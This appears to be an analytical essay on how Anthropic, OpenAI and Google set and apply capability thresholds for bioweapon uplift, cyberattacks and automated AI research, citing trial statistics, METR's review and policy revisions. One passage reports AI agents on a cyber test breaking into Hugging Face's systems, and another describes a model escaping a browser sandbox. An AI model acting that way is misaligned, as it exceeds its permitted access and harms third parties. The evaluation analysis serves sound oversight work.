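Some other evidence also supported caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists tested the model for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as safe, a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold, and anything in between as a reason to investigate further. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it matched or beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and short of the cut-off of 27.

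Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, with 55% and 64%, and Anthropic released it without ASL-3. That may well have been right, since Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker overall, but Anthropic evidently had no formula for combining the tests. This is normal for the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination would.

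### How much can a small trial show?

Suppose 3 of 10 people in a control group succeed at a task, and 6 of 10 succeed with the model. The ratio is 2. To find a rough 95% interval, take the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/6 − 1/10 + 1/3 − 1/10) ≈ 0.55.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an interval from 0.7 to 5.9, which includes both a ratio of 1, meaning no uplift, and a ratio of 5.

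Both possibilities are realistic. If the model made no difference and nine of the twenty people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would put six or more of them in the model group about 18% of the time. If the true success rates were instead 12% without the model and 60% with it, a fivefold uplift, three or more of the ten controls would still succeed about 11% of the time. The model would then look much less helpful than it was. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates as in the example, the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.8.

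Anthropic's trial was about the same size as the small one, but it measured scores on a scale, so its interval depends on how much the scores varied. Anthropic reports 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group but doesn't explain what the ± means. If it is the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the standard error of the average, the interval is about 0.8 to 7.6. Either way, the trial couldn't rule out a true ratio of 2.8 or higher, so Anthropic had a good statistical reason not to treat 2.53 as a pass, though it didn't give that reason.

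Laboratory trials test more directly whether AI models help people carry out biological work. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot that Anthropic ran with eight people in 2024. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial from the summer of 2025, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them.

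That is a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because so few of the 153 participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

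If 2.8 is the right cut-off for laboratory work, the pooled estimate for mid-2025 models is well below it, and even the top of the interval is slightly below it. This is some evidence that ASL-3 was stricter than necessary for Opus 4, although nobody could have known this when Anthropic made the decision. The evidence is far from conclusive. Ho and Berg had warned that such trials can exaggerate uplift by supplying a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get, and can understate it by giving participants less time and motivation than an attacker would have.

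### The biological tests of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that used a different kind of cut-off. Biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would consider the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18.

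The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the six people with only the internet. Ten people with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. A previous group with the even older Opus 4.5 had averaged fewer failures than that, at 5.6. That group spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but with groups this small the difference could also be chance.

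The new cut-off avoids requiring a ratio that nobody can reach. But it measures how well people perform with the model rather than how much the model adds. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 10%. One possible reason is that if each failure had an independent 10% chance of occurring, about 15% of protocols would contain no failures, whereas at an average of 4.3 failures fewer than 1% would. A company could argue that the danger starts when 15% of protocols contain no failures, and critics could then dispute that figure.

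The participants were also biologists with PhDs, while the threshold concerns people with something like an undergraduate degree. If the biologists can't produce a working protocol with the model's help, less trained people probably can't either. But the model might still improve a novice's chances by a larger factor than an expert's, and several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least.

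Mythos Preview did pass Anthropic's cut-off on two other tests, both long virology tasks, narrowly on one and easily on the other. The median expert also gave it 2 out of 4 for uplift, the level Anthropic had chosen as a meaningful sign that a model could help with known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it was "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed that threshold, and applied safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

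By June, Anthropic was also less certain about the threshold for novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 was below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Until the May revision, the threshold covered significant help to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, so on a literal reading Mythos 5 might have crossed the old version. Anthropic had rejected that reading in April, arguing that by this standard many models already met the threshold simply by making such teams more productive.

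OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It tested whether the model could help novices by giving it sets of questions on laboratory problems and comparing its scores with those of experts (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). On three of the four sets, the cut-off is the score of an expert at or near the 80th percentile. OpenAI presumably reasons that a model that beats most experts could replace one as an adviser, but it doesn't explain why it uses the 80th percentile rather than, for example, the average. For one set it tested only twelve experts, so the cut-off depends heavily on the scores of a few people near the top.

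| Test | Cut-off | Basis for the cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapon-planning trial | Acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, significant risk at 5 or more | Unpublished threat analysis | Opus 4: 2.53 |
| Anthropic, virus protocol trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | No derivation given | Mythos Preview: 4.3 |
| Anthropic, virology questions | 22.1% | Average expert | Mythos Preview: 57.4% |
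| OpenAI, same virology questions | 31% | Expert near the 80th percentile | Astra: 55.8% |
| OpenAI, published laboratory protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | Astra: 41.4% |
| OpenAI, predicting protein function | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | Astra: 0.40 |

As the table shows, Anthropic and OpenAI use different cut-offs for the same virology questions. The difference had no effect here because both models scored far above both cut-offs, but a model that scored 25% would have passed only one of them.

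Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs for help to novices. It exceeded one of these only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the cut-off of 80%. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and added that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion. For the Critical threshold, which concerns novel threats, OpenAI introduced three tests and wrote that setting a cut-off for each was "difficult". Astra scored below the cut-off on all three. OpenAI is open about how provisional these cut-offs are, but outsiders can learn little from a survey of 14 experts unless OpenAI also publishes what it asked them and how much they disagreed.

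### Should a company act before it knows?

Under the rule-out standard, these tests don't have to prove that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 required ASL-3, but had not determined whether it did.

The main argument for the standard is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Unnecessary filters block some legitimate researchers, while missing filters could contribute to a pandemic. If the second mistake is 100 times as harmful as the first, adding the safeguards is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, praised Anthropic for acting without waiting for conclusive evidence. He argued that a model that might need the safeguards soon needs them now. Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable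 amateurs to build a biological weapon, but still considered activating the safeguards largely justified because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility.

Requiring proof of safety can also improve a company's incentives by giving it a reason to run a bigger trial. A small, noisy trial works in the company's favour if it only has to act on proof of danger. But the requirement only helps if the company takes the noise into account. If the ± in Anthropic's 2025 trial was a standard error, the interval for Sonnet 4 ran from about 0.5 to 5.3, so the trial didn't rule out dangerous uplift from that model either.

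The main weakness is that a company can apply the standard indefinitely without saying what evidence would settle the matter. Anthropic didn't say what results would have shown whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. Eleven months later, it was still unsure about the much more capable Mythos Preview. It also explained that once strong safeguards are in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. That is a sensible use of its staff's time. But people who think the safeguards are excessive haven't been told what result would support their case, and those who think they came too late can't establish when the model crossed the threshold.

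The ambiguity can also make it unclear whether a company has kept its other promises. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had, and asked whether this distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

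When OpenAI announced its decision on Astra on 7 August 2026, it similarly cited a few days of internal evaluations and the assessments of unnamed experts. It published neither scores nor a cut-off, so readers could not see how close the model was to the cut-off.

In response to the finding, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

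Some of the delay had another cause, though. OpenAI dates its two-week training pause to an earlier incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. It is hard to tell how much the Critical finding alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

OpenAI had much more evidence when it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. Astra's score of 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws was weak evidence, because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, and in one task it did recall a different flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

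The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

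The cyber test was more direct than any of the biological tests. Astra carried out the kind of attack that the threshold describes, so nobody had to guess how a written plan would translate into a real attack. A company can safely let a model attack its own copy of a browser, but it can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. This difference explains how OpenAI could get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion in 25 days, while Anthropic remained unsure about biology for most of a year.

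OpenAI still had to interpret the result, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and its detailed account covers one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI includes these findings in the system card without explaining how they fit with its own. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, despite drawbacks for itself and its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

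## What happened when models approached the threshold for automated AI research?

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. A model that is good at this harms nobody directly, so the case for a threshold on AI research is less obvious than the case for one on weapons. Anthropic argues that faster AI research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly. A safeguard that takes a year to build would not be ready for a model that arrives in six months.

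Anthropic has reworded this threshold several times since early 2025 and declared it met in November 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning twice, seeing private evidence both times, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, called AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It would reach the higher one when it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which includes better algorithms as well as more computing power. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing ways a model with misaligned goals could do damage, and explain what it had done about them.

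The lower level proved hard to test, although it has an intuitive appeal because Anthropic knows what its junior researchers do. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, while admitting that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had partly prepared for this problem when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It could then do much of what the threshold required without first settling whether a model had crossed it.

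Two weeks after this admission, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer used a junior researcher as the benchmark. The new threshold covers models that can fully automate, "or otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic planned to test only AI research for the time being. It would treat the threshold as crossed once a model made it possible to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

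The threshold used to describe a job that a model could do, but now describes the speed of research as a whole. The new wording is probably harder to meet, since a company could replace its most junior researchers without coming close to doubling its progress. Anthropic's published reason, which applied to all of its thresholds, was that it could not yet specify the evaluations in detail and so would rely on arguments for safety rather than fixed levels. It also wrote that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research might be sensible, although it had just removed an earlier one.

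Readers soon noticed that "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI had doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. In version 3.1 of the policy, on 2 April, Anthropic said that it meant the first, and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. By version 3.4, in July, the threshold also covered a doubling that Anthropic expected but had not yet observed. METR describes this threshold as an early-warning threshold.

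Anthropic's policy includes an example of what doubling means. Suppose that the effective scale of the best models normally grows by a factor of 9 each year. Two normal years then multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so if progress doubles, one year has to deliver a factor of 81. It is tempting to answer 18, but that would be far too low. In general, when progress runs at *s* times its normal pace,

yearly scale-up = 9^*s*.

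A pace of 1.5 gives a scale-up of 27, and a pace of 1.97 gives about 76, so small differences in pace make large differences to the models at the end of the year.

The word "effective" matters because a regulator who watched only the size of training runs could easily have missed an acceleration of this kind. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

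### Why twice the productivity isn't twice the progress

Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and they can't speed that up by typing faster. A simple model from economics shows how much this matters:

pace of progress = (researchers' productivity)^*a* × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − *a*).

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much progress depends on people's work. If *a* is one half and computing power stays the same, doubling everyone's productivity makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. Productivity would have to quadruple for progress to double. Nobody knows the true value of *a*, and the formula leaves out a lot, but it shows why version 3.1 made a substantive change, since Anthropic would reach the threshold much sooner under the productivity reading.

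Anthropic has mostly measured productivity by asking its staff. *wunan's shortform*, a set of forum posts, discusses a system card in which heavy users of the model reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. By then, models were already scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's tests of AI research, so the tests could provide little evidence against the staff's estimates.

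wunan didn't believe the figures, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. There is good evidence for that suspicion. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them about 19% slower. The models have improved enormously since, so the slowdown itself probably tells us little about 2026. The gap between what people felt and what happened is harder to dismiss.

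Later estimates of how much AI multiplied employees' productivity were higher. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined what that figure meant. Taken literally, it meant that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give them up for staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer had reached 12 by October 2026, based on informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

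Counting code avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Suppose a researcher who used to spend half their time coding now codes eight times as fast. The same mix of work takes 56% of the time it used to, so they are only about 1.8 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that productivity had more than doubled if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

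These numbers could all be roughly right without Anthropic being anywhere near twelve times as fast at improving its models. If *a* were one quarter, for example, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

### The right conclusion from weak evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It argued mainly that Opus 4.6, though very good at long software tasks, was far from able to fully automate research in any key field. The evidence included internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

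METR reviewed this argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Evidence from after the model's release persuaded METR, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field.

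A reviewer can reasonably use that last piece of evidence, but a company can't use it when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic had reached a correct answer without showing that its method was reliable. METR also pointed out that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automates it. Anthropic had included this possibility in its new threshold in February, with the phrase "or otherwise dramatically accelerate", but its argument dealt mostly with full automation.

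By the time of the next risk report, in August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. It therefore concluded, with less confidence than before, that it had not met the threshold. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reason for the lower confidence was that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

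The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated its figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in this private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

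This seems right. In the policy's example, 1.97 and 2 correspond to scale-ups of 76 and 81, and nobody can measure research progress that finely. The burden of proof also matters. Under the rule-out standard that Anthropic had applied to Opus 4 and biological weapons, a "plausible" crossing would have been enough. Anthropic instead used its best estimate, which is an odd choice for an early warning because such a threshold is meant to prompt a reaction before the danger is certain.

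The choice also caused a delay. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic declared it met 118 days late. If progress was running at double speed, that delay covered nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. METR also considered the risk from those models low, so the delay was more a failure to warn in time than a sign that the models were dangerous.

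### How METR measured the pace

METR's second review was part of a larger investigation. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models.

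The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. It places models on a timeline by date and compares how quickly scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they have risen since. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR found it useful to know the date when most employees could start using it. Including unreleased models can affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

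METR estimated that scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index tracks effective scale as Anthropic's example assumes, the ends of that interval correspond to effective scale growing 27-fold and about 470-fold a year. The interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include or how to fit the index. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

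When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later growth and weaken the case that the threshold was crossed. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would leave the case mostly intact.

From this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks use problems with clear answers, while much of research is deciding which problem to work on. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*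 that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's threshold is about AI doubling the pace of research, but other things can speed up research too. Even a perfectly measured factor of 1.9 therefore wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. AI would then have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, for a factor of 1.7.

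The choice of baseline could shift the answer in the other direction. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas version 3.0 of the policy refers to 2018–2024. If progress was already faster in the later period, then progress 1.9 times as fast as in that period would be more than 1.9 times as fast as in 2018–2024. An outsider could use these points to argue that the threshold was or was not crossed, without seeing any secret data.

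The rest of the case is harder to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that much of the evidence it withheld was open to more than one interpretation.

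Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the company has found ways to double the speed of AI research, publishing them would spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore knows that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next year, but can't check the reasoning behind that conclusion.

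### November 2026

METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it also amended its prospectus that month. Securities law gives companies good reason not to play down risks in a prospectus.

The determination did not openly contradict the August report because it was based on expected future models. An expected doubling meets the threshold even if the current pace is slightly lower. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 could also contain a different finding that month without contradicting the determination, since a system card describes only one model. But the basis matters to anyone trying to check the company, because METR's evidence was about past progress, while a forecast about unreleased models rests on information that only Anthropic has.

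The practical consequences were modest. Anthropic's plans for this threshold in version 3.0 call for ambitious research projects on security, systematic checks for dangerous goals in Claude, and central records of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for threats and suspicious behaviour. Anthropic would also improve its search for jailbreaks and publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside party. The plans do not include a halt to training or release.

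Anthropic had already begun much of this work. It launched the security projects by April and met its target for finding jailbreaks in October. The determination also means that Anthropic now has "highly capable" models, as the policy defines the term, which is a condition for both of its promises to delay for safety.

The recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. A developer with such a model should be able to withstand attackers backed by leading states, and to stop insiders, including the chief executive, from using the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence in its risk assessments, since those systems may be doing much of the analysis by then.

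On 30 November, Anthropic went beyond what the threshold required. Along with the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported, it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that it was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. The delay was for at least six weeks, and Amodei said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

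Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This rule addresses the danger behind the threshold. If each generation of models helps to build the next, the wait keeps each cycle at least two weeks long. That hardly matters when a generation takes six months, but it would matter a great deal if a generation took one month.

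Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and instead presented these actions as first steps towards legislation that would, among other things, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The pause is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do than of how the threshold worked, because the policy did not require them to pause. It may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, at a time when the company faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety.

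### OpenAI's and Google's lines

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. This threshold is based on how much a model helps researchers, which is much closer to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected in version 3.1. If Anthropic's staff are even half right about their own productivity, a company using a threshold like this would probably have crossed it well before the pace of progress doubled.

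OpenAI's Critical threshold is far higher. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. METR's estimate puts Anthropic far below a fivefold pace. In Anthropic's example, making five years of progress in one would mean a scale-up of about 59,000 times (9^5). Requiring the pace to last for months guards against mistaking a lucky release for a trend, but at that speed OpenAI would see more than a year of ordinary progress while waiting for confirmation.

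Google's 2025 framework also had two thresholds. A model would reach the first if it substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The first resembles Anthropic's current threshold, and the second resembles the one Anthropic dropped, except that the model must automate the work of an entire team rather than a junior researcher.

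The three companies evidently agree that AI could speed up AI research dangerously, but they disagree on how large a speedup is too large. Anthropic's factor of 2 falls between OpenAI's two levels. An early-warning threshold should depend on how long the safeguards take to build, though a factor of 2 is easy to remember and Anthropic can reasonably say that any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a company needs a year to secure its models against leading states, and expects models that require such security to be two years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles, they will arrive in one year, which leaves no slack. If they were three years away at the old pace, the company would have six months to spare. None of the three companies gives a calculation like this for its threshold.

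### Did Anthropic move the line?

A suspicious reader could tell the story this way. Anthropic had a threshold for replacing a junior researcher, but as soon as it struggled to show that its models were below it, it wrote a new one about doubling the field's progress. When readers pointed out that this might mean doubled productivity, which staff were already reporting, Anthropic chose the interpretation that was harder to meet. It then told the public that the speedup was below a factor of 2, while privately considering it plausible that it was above.

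A more charitable reading also fits these events. Replacing a junior researcher was always a proxy for how quickly AI improves, which is what matters, and a company that learned this from experience should have changed its threshold. Version 3.0 said "AI progress", which more naturally means progress in AI than the productivity of the people working on it, so version 3.1 probably did record what Anthropic had meant all along. Anthropic also invited METR in for eleven weeks, let it publish an unwelcome conclusion, and declared the threshold met five days later. A company determined to avoid crossing its threshold would be very unlikely to do that.

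The second version seems closer to the truth about the April clarification. The February change is harder to defend. There was a good case for adding a threshold based on the pace of progress, but a weaker one for removing the lower threshold just when Anthropic could no longer confidently say that its models were below it. Keeping both would have taken little extra work, because Anthropic had already volunteered to write the sabotage reports. To its credit, Anthropic kept the concern about misaligned models and gave sabotage a separate threshold in version 3.0. But nobody outside the company can now say whether or when a Claude model became able to do a junior researcher's job.

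The consequences of crossing the threshold for automated research changed more than the wording did. Before February, crossing it could have obliged Anthropic to stop until its safeguards were adequate. By November, crossing it mainly committed Anthropic to work it had already started. Anthropic therefore had less and less to lose by admitting that it had crossed the threshold, which counts against the idea that it was desperate to stay below it. This also makes the admission weaker evidence that Anthropic would have kept its old promise.

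## Can an outsider show that the reasoning is wrong?

A claim is *falsifiable* if some observation could show that it is false. It is *reviewable* if people other than its author can check the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. A claim can have one property without the other. For example, if a company says that its model broke into a replica network 6 times out of 50, the claim is falsifiable, but outsiders can't review it while the company keeps the records private.

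The limit in the water-supply example, 0.1 percentage points of added yearly risk, is a value judgement, so it isn't falsifiable, but outsiders can still contest it. They might show that the company accepts less risk from a milder harm, that it never consulted the people who would lose their water, or that it relied on a factual mistake, such as an inflated estimate of what stricter safeguards would cost. Any of these could be a good reason to lower the limit, but none would prove 0.1 wrong the way a recount could prove that the model succeeded 7 times and not 6.

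The rest of the reasoning behind a threshold is at least partly factual, but testing it by waiting for disasters would take too long. Suppose a company believes that its models add almost no risk of a pandemic, when they actually add 1% a year. There would be about a 90% chance of going ten years without a pandemic caused by the models, and it would take about 300 years without one to rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence. To test the reasoning sooner, outsiders need claims they can check about the steps that lead to the harm.

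Anthropic published some claims of this kind in August 2026, about novel biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) relates that the company put the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the result for ten actors.

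A historian of weapons programmes can dispute this. Mowshowitz thought the estimated chance of an attempt was too low for large nations that expected to succeed. If that chance were 50% and the other figures were at the top of their ranges, the total would be 1 in 10 per decade. The estimate may well be wrong, but outsiders can see which number to dispute and how much changing it would affect the total.

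### Four tests for a threshold

Four questions help to show how far outsiders can check a threshold:

- Does the company say what observation would prove the line misplaced?
- Did it fix the test cut-off before it saw the result?
- Could an outsider reproduce the determination from published evidence?
- Does the company explain its revisions?

Timing matters because a company that chooses its standard after seeing the results can fool itself without being dishonest. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of four independent tests. If the company decides in advance which test counts, the model's chance of passing is 30%. If it sees all four results and then decides that the most reassuring test was the most realistic, the chance rises to 76%, because the model needs to pass only one.

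The table applies the questions to three thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| Question | Anthropic, novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would prove the line misplaced? | Not stated, though evidence could refute its claim about scarce experts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cut-off fixed before the result? | No commitment to fix tests in advance | Unclear: the system card gives cut-offs and scores together | Unclear: the framework describes the threshold only in words |
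| Determination reproducible? | Partly: outsiders agreed, but lacked key details | Mostly, for the finding on Astra | No: "severe" has no definition |
| Revisions explained? | Partly: marked-up versions, with brief reasons for some changes | Partly: reasons for dropping some dangers from its list | Little: the 2025 framework mentions "ongoing analysis" without details |

None of the companies passes the first test. Anthropic comes closest, because it makes a causal claim that could turn out to be false. It could have added, for example, that it would move the threshold if well-funded teams with a world-leading specialist kept failing at a harmless project of similar difficulty, which would suggest that scarce expertise isn't the main barrier.

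Anthropic used to do better on the timing of its tests, because its first policy relied on evaluations that it specified beforehand and its board approved. It dropped this approach in October 2024 because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come grouped in levels.

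OpenAI does best on reproducibility. Anyone can compare Astra's biology scores with the cut-offs and see why OpenAI treated the model as High. But a precautionary finding is much easier to reproduce than a reassuring one, because a few high scores are enough to show that a company can't rule out danger. To confirm that a model is safe, an outsider has to know how thoroughly the company looked for dangerous capabilities.

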